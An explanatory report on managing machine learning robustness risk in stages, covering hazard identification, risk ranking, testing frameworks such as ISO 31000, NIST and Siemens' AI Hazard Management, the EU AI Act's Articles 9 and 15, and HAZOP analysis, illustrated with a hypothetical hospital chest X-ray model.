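# Managing machine learning robustness risk in stages: identifying hazards, ranking risks and testing

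## Robustness, hazard and risk, and why the work is divided into stages

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually test it on examples held back from the same data, and a good score shows that the model works on more data of that kind. In use, the model also receives other kinds of data, because hospitals replace scanners, snow covers road signs, customers change their habits, and people sometimes try to fool it. Robustness is the ability of a model, or of a larger system that contains one, to keep a stated level of performance when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways.

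Operating conditions are a written description of who should use the system, where, and on what inputs. Engineers often call this the operational design domain. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) sketches something close to one for a tool that drafts reports from MRI scans. The list includes scanners from the four largest vendors, comparisons of up to five images, the major organs and body sections, and permission to refuse the task when image quality is too low.

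A perturbation is a defined change that someone makes to an input. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, write it as a function $P(x,k)$, where $x$ is an image and $k$ sets the strength of the change. For JPEG compression, $k$ is the quality setting; for artificial fog, it has two parts, density and frequency. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data the model receives in use. Nobody has a formula for the shift from one hospital's patients and machines to another's, so testers often use perturbations as stand-ins for it.

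### A robustness claim has three parts

The claim "this model is robust" is too vague to test. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) ask for a statement of what is being assessed, the condition under which it has to perform, and the behaviour that must hold, with an acceptance criterion. Later, 128 practitioners rated the paper's requirements. An acceptance criterion is the result, fixed before the test, that the system must reach to pass. How strict it should be depends on the use. For example, a model that supports clinical decisions should get much less tolerance than a spam filter, according to *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024).

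An example of a claim with all three parts is that an image classifier labels at least 55% of test images correctly when they carry random (Gaussian) noise, averaged over five set strengths. The 55% threshold is invented, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports real results that can be checked against it. The paper compares an ordinary version of the Inception v3 classifier with a version trained on noisy images. The ordinary version got 40.3% of noisy test images right and 60.0% of images with artificial fog. The noise-trained version got 67.5% and 54.0%. Noise training therefore raised accuracy under noise above the threshold, but if the same threshold is applied to fog, the noise-trained version fails where the ordinary one passed. A team that tested only noise would have reported an improvement, and so would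 a team that looked only at the average over all the distortions, which rose from 45.0% to 52.6%.

Other experiments had different results. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave a more modern type of image network extra training on either blurred or noisy pictures. Training on the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but barely changed its accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise barely changed its accuracy on blurred ones. The most encouraging result is in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), where training on noise of a well-chosen strength also helped against blur, weather and digital distortions taken together.

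That last result and the fog figures can both hold, because average performance over many distortions can rise while performance under fog falls. The noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues also improved on several kinds of blur and on JPEG compression. Robustness does sometimes transfer to other distortions, but only a test under fog can show whether it transferred to fog.

The 2019 percentages illustrate the logic but are a poor guide to current models. The fog and noise figures come from the ImageNet-C benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that most of the distortions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on web images, because those images already include blur and compression artefacts. A high score on the benchmark may reflect earlier exposure to its distortions more than an ability to handle new ones.

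Even a hazard as familiar as rain needs a precise definition, including whether the rain is real or artificial. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 openly available models on questions about driving videos. Some videos had artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog added, and others were filmed in real conditions of those kinds. The model MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 under all four artificial conditions and lost to it under all four real ones. The two sets also use different source videos and different questions, so the weather may not explain the whole reversal. Artificial weather was still useful for training, since training on the synthetic set raised another model's accuracy on the real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. But passing a test on artificial rain only supports a claim about artificial rain, and a team that wants to claim more would need to test on real rain.

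### Natural change, attack and drift

Some changes to a model's inputs are natural, meaning that nobody designs them to cause errors, such as snow on a traffic sign in a place where it rarely snows, or a different make of scanner. Others are attacks, such as the noise Ben Braiek and Khomh mention, which is too faint for a person to see but makes a model label a harmless mole as a malignant tumour. Drift is change that builds up over time, as when a hospital's patients grow older, or the economy changes and borrowers stop behaving as they did in the training data.

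The distinction matters because a test for one can miss the other almost completely. Ford and colleagues make this exact. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. For random corruption, the quantity of interest is the chance that a corrupted input $x$, drawn from the distribution $q$ of corrupted images, falls outside that set:

$$\Pr_{x\sim q}[x\notin E].$$

For an attack, it is the chance that an ordinary input, drawn from the distribution $p$ of clean images, has no error within some small distance $\epsilon$ of it:

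$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\epsilon].$$

The corruption measure averages over random draws, while the attack measure depends on the single nearest mistake, which can be very near in images because they consist of thousands of numbers. Suppose a linear model, the simplest kind, errs on only 1% of the noisy versions of a small colour picture, where each version adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the picture's 3,072 numbers. A typical noisy version lies about 5.54 units from the original, but the nearest error is about 0.23 units away, more than twenty times closer. A random test will almost never land on that error, but an attacker searches for it. The neural networks tested came close to this prediction.

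A claim about attacks therefore has to include a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. A claim about drift needs a date, because results become outdated when the incoming data, the model or its surroundings change, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. The categories also overlap. According to Xian and colleagues, accidentally cropping an image or deleting a few words can disrupt a model much as deliberate manipulation would.

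### From hazard to harm

A drop in accuracy can lead to harm, and safety engineering has two older terms for describing that possibility, hazard and risk. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, uses the same words. Risk, in an IEC (2013) entry, combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk in almost the same way. For a machine learning model, a hazard is a condition or change that could make the model fail and so lead to harm.

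A hypothetical hospital uses a model to flag the chest X-rays a radiologist should read first. The hospital buys a scanner from a maker whose images the model has never processed. The unfamiliar scanner is the hazard, although it has not yet hurt anyone. Its images have a different contrast, and the model gives a low score to a seriously ill patient's X-ray, which is the failure. The X-ray waits in the queue, treatment starts late and the patient gets worse, which is the harm. The risk is how likely the new scanner is to injure a patient through this chain of events, and how bad the injury would be.

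The chain of events can stop at any step. For example, a radiologist with a short queue may read the X-ray within minutes anyway. The medical-device standard ISO 14971 therefore has a separate term, the hazardous situation, for the circumstance in which people are exposed to a hazard. The Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation* explains that incorrect information can injure people only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it.

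The step from hazard to failure is well documented for chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on images from one American hospital and tested them on images from elsewhere. On X-rays from Stanford, one model's sensitivity (the share of true cases that it flags) fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or about one case in 121, for edema, which is fluid in the lungs. For an enlarged heart it fell from 0.409 to 0.136. The model could still rank X-rays with these findings above X-rays without them quite well, but the cut-off score for raising a flag, which the team had tuned on images from the original hospital, failed. The other model's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, instead rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

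*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Models that moved between X-ray collections mostly kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, the share of images without a finding that they correctly classify as negative. They therefore raised more false alarms, whereas the Stanford result was missed disease. These errors lead to different harms, so one hazard, the move to a new hospital, can create several risks of quite different size. It is harder to say how large those risks are, because both studies ran models on existing image collections and no patient's care depended on the output.

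### Why the work comes in stages

A team needs to rank risks mainly because it cannot test everything. When the strength of a perturbation varies continuously, one image has infinitely many altered versions, so Liu and colleagues could only sample them. They chose five evenly spaced strengths for each of nine kinds of edit, which makes a manageable 45 versions of every image. But if the nine kinds can also be combined, with each either absent or present at one of five strengths, a single image has about ten million versions. Even these do not cover changes such as a new scanner or an older group of patients.

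Testing also takes computing time, staff and equipment, and Owotogbe and colleagues observe that these demands limit both how much a team tests and how strong the resulting evidence is. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. Only 9.8% had an evaluation on data from an outside site. They advise testing the scenarios that matter most for the task instead of trying to cover every way performance might degrade.

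Somebody must then decide which scenarios those are. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), every tool for analysing robustness depends on human decisions, starting with what counts as a "small" change and what counts as a perturbation. Difficulty is a bad guide to what to test. In a study by He and colleagues, an AI model rated driving questions for relevance to safety from 0 to 100. The questions designed to be easiest averaged 73.0 and the hardest 51.5. In one rainy scene, 90% of the models failed to count the vehicles queuing on the left, but counting them matters much less than stopping for a red light.

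Dividing the work into stages gives each of these decisions a place where other people can find it and dispute it. Published frameworks name and order the steps in different ways, but the work has three main outputs:

| Output | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard register | Each hazard with its cause, affected component, possible harm, source and owner | What could make the system fail and hurt someone? |
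| Ranked list | The registered risks in order, with scores, evidence and a decision on each | Which of these comes first, and why? |
| Test results | Measured performance set against acceptance criteria | Does the system do well enough under this condition? |

In the hypothetical hospital, the new scanner is one entry in the register. Its rank depends on how many patients will be scanned on it and how a late reading would affect them. The hospital then tests the model on images from that scanner and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. If the model passes and patients still come to harm, the hospital can use its records to look for the mistake. The register may have described the wrong cause, or the test images may have been better than those the scanner usually produces.

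The stages only cover hazards that someone has thought of. A hazard missing from the register gets no score and no test, so the final results look the same as they would if it did not exist. Ford and colleagues came across a hazard that would be easy to miss. Their noise-trained classifier was right on 57% of images with the most severe noise when the program added the noise in memory. On the public copies of the same benchmark, which are compressed JPEG files, it was right on only 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. A hospital that moved its X-rays to a more compressed archive format might see a similar drop in accuracy on its patients' images, and its tests would not detect the problem unless someone had listed the archive as a hazard.

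## How published frameworks and the law order the stages

No single published framework has steps that correspond exactly to a hazard register, a ranked list and a set of test results. Some frameworks have no ranking step, others have no separate testing step, and they differ on which should come first. A team that ranks first has to judge how serious a risk is before it has measured anything, but testing first means choosing what to measure without knowing which risks are serious.

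### Where the frameworks draw the lines

The most general framework is ISO 31000, a set of international guidelines for managing any kind of risk. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the main steps of its 2009 edition as identification, estimation, evaluation and treatment. Estimation, which ISO calls analysis, means working out how large a risk is, and evaluation means deciding whether a risk of that size is acceptable. Teams easily treat estimation and evaluation as one step, but the two need different people. A data scientist can estimate how many seriously ill patients a model will miss, but has no special authority to decide how many missed patients a hospital should accept.

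NIST, the US standards agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) matches Map to risk identification, Measure to analysis and Manage to treatment. Govern covers the rules, roles and accountability behind the other three. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that general guidelines like those from ISO and NIST are too abstract to put into practice easily.

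Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, wrote a framework for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its four parts are identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. They drew on a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which found that most industries begin risk management with a planning step that includes setting acceptable levels of risk. Campos and colleagues moved that decision into analysis because the acceptable level may need different units for different risks, such as money for cyberattacks and casualties for biological weapons.

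Software engineers have a separate tradition called risk-based testing, which uses a risk assessment to guide the whole test process. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) divides that process into planning, design, implementation, execution and evaluation. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out steps that will be compulsory for some systems.

| Framework | Stages | Main outputs | Where testing happens |
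|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment | List of risks, estimate of each, decision on each, measures | Left to the user |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage | Roles and rules, risks in context, measurements, responses | Mainly in Measure |
| Risk-based testing | Risk assessment, then five test phases | Risk levels, test plan, test cases, test report | After the risk assessment |
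| AI Hazard Management | Hazard identification, risk assessment, risk treatment | Filtered hazard list, results against acceptance criteria, mitigations | Inside risk assessment |
| Frontier AI framework | Identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, governance | Harm scenarios, risk tolerance and thresholds, mitigations, assigned roles | In identification and in analysis |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Identification and analysis, estimation and evaluation, review of data from use, measures | Documented system, residual risk judged acceptable | During development and always before release |

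Only risk-based testing clearly places a ranking step between identifying risks and testing for them. In the frontier framework, developers do much of the ranking earlier, during identification, when they pick the most severe and probable harm scenarios to guide their evaluations. AI Hazard Management has no ranking step.

### Siemens' AI Hazard Management

Schnitzer and colleagues, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, wanted a process that a development team could follow alongside its ordinary work. Their process begins with a fixed list of 24 hazards, an idea they took from an EU machinery directive that lists typical hazards for the whole sector. They define a hazard more broadly than the IEC does, as an underlying cause that stops a system from working as intended, so their list includes insufficient documentation and poor design choices as well as mislabelled data and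 attacks on the training set.

"Lack of robustness" is number 20 on the list, but it covers only minor changes to the input. Several other entries concern robustness in the wider sense, such as rare or ambiguous inputs (number 19) and data drift (number 23). A hospital's unfamiliar scanner would probably come under "insufficient data representation" (number 13) or "operational data issues" (number 22), so two teams could easily record the same hazard under different numbers in their registers.

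Each hazard has three labels. The first lists the life-cycle stages in which it can arise: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second classifies it as technical, socio-technical or procedural, which affects how a team can assess it. The third indicates whether the problem is in the AI software or the wider application around it, and therefore who should deal with it.

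The team identifies hazards by filtering the list twice. It first keeps only the hazards labelled for the current life-cycle stage, which leaves nine of the 24 in the modelling stage. Domain experts and data scientists then remove those that do not matter for their use and record a reason for every decision.

The first filter can lead a team to consider a hazard too late. The list assigns data drift only to monitoring and maintenance, the last stage, although Schnitzer and colleagues note that developers can prepare for foreseeable shifts before release. A team that followed the labels literally would not consider drift until the system was running.

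The next step, risk assessment, merges ISO's estimation and evaluation, because Schnitzer and colleagues found that the two overlap heavily in AI development. The team chooses a metric and an acceptance criterion, runs the test and compares the result with the criterion. For example, it might measure how far accuracy drops on noisy data and compare the drop with the largest one it will accept. The team thus estimates the problem and decides whether it is acceptable in a single step.

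The merger saves a step, but what looks like a technical procedure now includes a value judgement about how large a fall in accuracy is tolerable. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend that domain experts, data scientists and business representatives set the criteria together. They point out that a false negative could do much more damage in medicine than in a tool that sorts job applicants.

Ten of the 24 hazards are procedural, such as a badly written description of the operating conditions, and have no numerical test. Instead, the people responsible justify their decisions in writing, and a second person checks whether the reasons make sense.

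If a result is unacceptable, the team moves to treatment, such as retraining the model on altered data, and then tests again. Retraining for robustness can lower a model's ordinary accuracy, so the team also has to recheck the criteria the model had already met. The team repeats these steps until the system meets every criterion or the team concludes that it cannot. In the latter case, the developer has to know about the remaining risk and add other safeguards.

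Every hazard left after filtering is assessed, so the process needs no ranking as long as the filtered list is short. Nine hazards are manageable, but a team with a hundred specific ones, each needing its own data, would soon have to choose which to assess.

### The power-grid case

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the process with a neural network used to detect high-impedance ground faults in a power grid. These faults can cause wildfires, and even specialists find them hard to spot. The network takes voltage and current over time as input and classifies a fault as present or absent. If it detects one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

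The project team did not use the framework while building this system. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated its use by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They report how the process would handle four of the 24 hazards.

One was discrimination against groups of people in the data. The interviewees ruled it out, since the network uses only electrical measurements.

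When assessing lack of robustness, they set aside deliberate attacks as extremely unlikely, reasoning that an attacker would need enormous effort to create deceptive data and get it into the system. They kept noise as a concern because measurements in a working grid may well be noisy. They planned to create a set of altered recordings, mostly by simulation, and to set a limit on how much worse the network could perform on them than on the originals.

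They also kept transparency to users, because acting on an alert can have severe consequences, such as shutting down the grid. No number measures transparency well, so the solution was a dashboard that shows the operator which input data led to an alert.

The last hazard was data drift. Temperature and humidity affect the measurements, and they differ between grids and shift as the climate changes. The response was to retrain the network when it moves to another grid and to check regularly whether new data still resemble the training data.

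Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case showed the framework to be effective, but the case cannot support that conclusion. They report no noise level, no limit on the fall in performance and no test result, and the retraining is hypothetical. The interviews show that people who know a system can follow the steps and give reasons that somebody else could check, but not that the network became more robust or that its developers would have overlooked these hazards without the framework.

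The case is also a weak test of the hazard list, because Schnitzer and colleagues compiled it with this application's requirements in mind. A better test would apply the list to a system that didn't influence its contents, and compare the hazards found with those a team finds without the list.

The decision about attacks is the most debatable of the four. It may well be right, but the stated reason covers only how likely an attack is, not how severe, and a successful one might mean a fire that nobody was warned about. The interviewees in effect ranked the risk during identification, before anyone had estimated the harm. Because the list assigns lack of robustness only to the modelling stage, the question would not come up again later. Campos and colleagues propose a much stricter standard for frontier models, under which developers could exclude a known risk only when scientists agree that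 it is negligible or unlikely to apply.

### Whether to rank or test first

The argument for ranking risks first is that testing is expensive and time is limited. Felderer and Schieferdecker write that "if there is high risk, then there will be serious testing". The team estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, then puts most of its testing effort into the highest risks. It can also use the ranking to decide when to stop testing, for example when it has covered every listed risk or when the residual risk is low enough.

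To do this, the team needs some idea of likelihood before it runs the tests. Felderer and Schieferdecker describe sources ranging from gut feeling to checklists and records of earlier failures. They also list warning signs, including complex products, new technology, many recent changes, many earlier defects and inexperienced developers.

Most of these signs concern the software and its developers, so they are less useful for machine learning. A hospital can buy a new scanner without anyone changing the model's code. Even an expert who expects the scanner to cause trouble may not predict what kind. In the X-ray tests by Chapagai and colleagues, moving to a new hospital lowered sensitivity in some cases and raised it in another.

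AI Hazard Management avoids some of this guessing, because the team measures how badly the model performs before deciding whether the problem is tolerable. But before testing, the team needs a suitable metric, an acceptance criterion and data that represent the hazard properly, and it may not have the data. For example, a hospital cannot test its model on images from a scanner that has not arrived yet, unless another hospital shares some.

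A test also measures only part of a risk. Testing the model on images from the new scanner can show how often it fails on them, but not how many patients would be affected or how serious the harm would be. A team that tests first still needs to get those estimates from other sources before it can compare the scanner with other hazards.

Under the frontier framework, developers leave some of the testing until late but decide in advance how they will interpret the results. They begin by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Aviation's tolerance is much stricter and better established. The US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a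 single plane.

Nobody can measure such a risk directly in a new AI model, so developers translate the tolerance into two kinds of threshold. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's success rate on certain hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the safeguards must meet the matching control threshold.

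A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the three quantities depend on each other. Suppose a model complies with a share $m$ of harmful requests, and a filter catches a share $c$ of those answers. If at most a share $T$ of harmful requests may succeed, the developer needs

$$m(1-c)\le T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\ge 1-\frac{T}{m}.$$

If the tolerance is one in a thousand and the model complies 2% of the time, the filter has to catch at least 95% of the harmful answers. If the model complies 10% of the time, the filter has to catch at least 99%. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the compliance rate and the filter's catch rate sets the limit on the third. A hospital could reason the same way about a model's missed cases and the share of them that radiologists catch in time.

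In real cases, the link between a test score and actual harm is rarely this simple. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to establish it. For instance, experts might estimate which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. If that estimate is badly wrong, the developer can meet every threshold and still exceed its risk tolerance.

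Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less pressure to release. The main tasks left for later are measuring the risk indicators and doing open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a predefined list. Because red-teaming can add new hazards to the register, developers cannot wait for a finished ranking before they start it.

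In practice, neither order is strict. Schnitzer and colleagues remove some hazards before testing, which already requires judging which ones matter, and Felderer and Schieferdecker allow the risks to be re-assessed after the tests. The sensible choice depends largely on how much time and effort a test takes. If a hospital can test the effect of noise in an afternoon by adding it to X-rays it already has, it should probably do so before ranking the risk from noise. If a test needs months of new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, the hospital has to rank first, even if the ranking is rough.

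### What Articles 9 and 15 of the EU AI Act require

The AI Act places its detailed requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in critical infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. A model that detects dangerous faults in a power grid could plausibly count as high-risk too.

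Article 9 requires a documented risk management system that runs throughout the life of a high-risk system. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, it has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
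3. Evaluate other risks that come to light in data collected after release.
4. Adopt measures to address the risks identified in the first step.

The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Providers that must already manage risk under other EU laws, such as makers of medical devices, may combine the two processes.

Article 9 requires testing in paragraphs separate from the four steps, partly to help find the best measures and partly to check that the system performs consistently and complies with the law. A provider may test at any time during development but must test before release, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A company that sells an X-ray model therefore cannot measure the model's sensitivity on a new scanner and decide afterwards that the figure is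 good enough. However, Article 9 sets no figures, so a provider could still formally comply by choosing an easy threshold in advance.

This wording does not specify whether ranking or testing comes first, and Article 9 does not require a ranked list. It does require that someone judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A provider can use a ranking to decide what to test first, but it must still judge the residual risk of the lowest-ranked hazards.

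*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers also have to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

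A separate paragraph of Article 15 covers attacks. It requires systems to resist unauthorised attempts to change their outputs or performance, with defences that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, those defences must cover manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The words "where appropriate" could allow a decision like the one in the power-grid case, but a provider would need a stronger argument than that an attack takes a lot of effort.

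Article 15 does not define "appropriate" numerically either. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Commission must also write guidelines on applying the article. For most providers, though, the practical detail will come from technical standards.

### Application dates and the missing standards

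The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Their original starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due. The regulation gives late standards, late guidance and late national authorities as the reasons. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

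- **2 December 2027** for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The hypothetical hospital's X-ray model would most likely fall under the later date. The exact requirements for it are still uncertain, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The Act now applies less directly to machinery, whose AI requirements will come mainly through the EU's machinery regulation.

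Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older model that a public authority would have to make compliant.

The law presumes that a system meets the relevant requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard, and the rest were still in development.

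The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. A company that follows it still has no harmonised standard for deciding whether its risk management satisfies Article 9 or whether its model is robust enough for Article 15.

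The risk management standard, EN 18228, is still a draft. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as prEN 18228 among the standards under development. VDE, a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject, already describes its contents as if it were finished in *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026). In VDE's account, the process starts with risk analysis and assessment, followed by testing, risk control, a judgement on the residual risk, a review and monitoring after release. Although testing comes after assessment in this order, VDE also expects the tests to identify critical risks early on.

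VDE says the draft adds an order of preference among measures that Article 9 lacks, with safe design first, then protective measures, then user information. That seems slightly overstated, since Article 9 already reserves control measures for risks that a provider cannot eliminate.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* shows that the Commission asked for specifications on robustness separate from those for accuracy and cybersecurity. An older sheet from Portail Qualité lists a draft, prEN 18229-2, that combines accuracy and robustness. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks, but following it does not bring the same legal presumption. Until the European standard is ready, a provider preparing for Article 15 has to choose its own metrics and thresholds and be able to defend them.

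## Identifying hazards and writing the hazard register

Article 9 requires providers to identify a system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but it does not prescribe a method for finding them. Safety engineers have several methods, and one of the best known is about fifty years old. Whichever ones a team chooses, it should work in this order:

1. Write down the operating conditions.
2. Map the system's components and the data that flow between them.
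3. Search for hazards with more than one method.
4. Merge entries that describe the same hazard.
5. Record every hazard it leaves out, with the reason.

The remaining hazards go into the hazard register, which the team later ranks.

### The X-ray example and its operating conditions

The rest of this report uses one set of invented numbers for the hypothetical hospital. Its model checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and presses on it. The hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, and 1,000 of them show a collapsed lung. Under ordinary conditions, the model flags 940 of those (94%) and misses 60. Those 60 patients wait their turn in the radiologist's queue, and a late diagnosis can be fatal.

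The 94% figure is hard to interpret until the hospital has written down what ordinary conditions are. Suppose the patients are adults standing upright, the scanners are ones the hospital already owns, and the images are sharp and show both lungs completely. A radiologist reads every X-ray, whether or not the model flags it. Many hazards are departures from these conditions, so a vague description makes them harder to notice.

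### Mapping the system

*EAM Diagrams*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner, proposes drawing three diagrams of an AI system. One of them, the environment diagram, shows the system's purpose, operating conditions, inputs and outputs, and the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by it. These surroundings can greatly change a risk. For example, doors along the edge of a station platform make a driverless train much less likely to hit anyone.

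The architecture diagram shows how data moves through the running system. In the hospital, an X-ray goes from the scanner to an image archive, then through a program that crops it, then to the model. The model produces a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a flag. Every component in the diagram must receive some data and produce some, and all intermediate data must come from one component and go to another. These rules help a team notice missing components. If nobody can say which component delivers the image to the model, someone has probably forgotten the cropping program, which is easy to overlook because it involves no machine learning.

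The modelling diagram covers how the developers built the model, including the training and test data, the design choices and the evaluation.

The diagrams cannot show feedback loops, because they don't allow an output to return as an input. If the hospital retrained the model every year on radiologists' reports that the model's flags had influenced, the architecture diagram would not show the loop. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit systems that keep learning after release.

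### Why one search is not enough

The most direct evidence for using several methods comes from a clinic that did not use machine learning. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff worked from the same map of the service. One group used structured brainstorming, asking "what if" questions about each step. The other used a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis, considering how each step could fail.

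The brainstorming group found 61 risks and the failure-mode group found 72. Only 17 of the 61 had a full match on the failure-mode group's list, and 33 had no match. The failure-mode group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these 12 had a full match on the brainstorming group's list, and seven had no match.

The methods may not be the main reason for the difference. The groups contained different people, and the brainstorming session lasted two hours while the other method took six. Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied the same method to the same process but identified few of the same risks. A team that wants a second search to find new risks should therefore change the people as well as the method.

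### Guideword analysis

Engineers in the chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1970s. It rests on the assumption that problems arise when something deviates from what the designers intended. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Assemble a team of experts who know the system and agree on the scope.
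2. Divide the system into nodes, each of which represents a function.
3. Combine the attributes of each node, such as the value or timing of its data, with guide words such as "no", "less", "part of", "early" and "other than". Each combination is a possible deviation.
4. For each dangerous deviation, record the hazard, its causes and ways to reduce it.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply HAZOP to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and wind-farm cables. They begin by listing what the vehicle must do on its mission: recognise every object due for inspection, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from equipment and dock safely.

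One item they examined is the flow of data from the object detector to the software that avoids obstacles and plans the route. The attribute is "data value", the guide word is "wrong value", and the cause is a misclassification, meaning that the detector gives an object the wrong label. The planning software then works from false information, so the vehicle navigates erratically, comes too close to the equipment and may collide with it. The countermeasures include a backup acoustic guidance system, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping the maximum safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain. A countermeasure can create new safety requirements, so the team repeats the HAZOP after adding one.

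The chain links a classifier's behavior to pipeline damage, and a team needs that link to rank the risk later. It also helps the team separate dangerous misclassifications from harmless ones.

A HAZOP depends heavily on how the team words the intended behaviour. In the list by Dong and colleagues, the vehicle must avoid all obstacles it has *perceived* and keep its distance from equipment it has *detected and recognised*. A vehicle that hits a pipe it never detected has broken neither rule as written. The guide word "no value" should prompt the team to consider this case, provided they work through every guide word and don't stop at "wrong value".

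A HAZOP of the running system also tends to miss causes that arise during the model's development. It can list misclassification as a cause but has no node for the training data. Qi and colleagues therefore add two more levels, one for the development process and one for the inside of the model, with new guide words such as "invalid", "incapable" and "perturbed". For example, at the development level, "wrong" combined with "label" describes data that people labelled incorrectly, which leads to low accuracy. "Perturbed" refers to interference by an outside attacker.

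The unfamiliar scanner is harder to identify with guide words. It works as its maker intended and produces good X-rays, so "wrong value" does not describe its images. "Other than" could reveal it, but only if somebody has listed the make of scanner as an attribute. The guide words work better for the hospital's other image problems. "Part of" suggests an X-ray with a piece missing, and "less" applied to sharpness suggests blur.

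### Failure modes of the development pipeline

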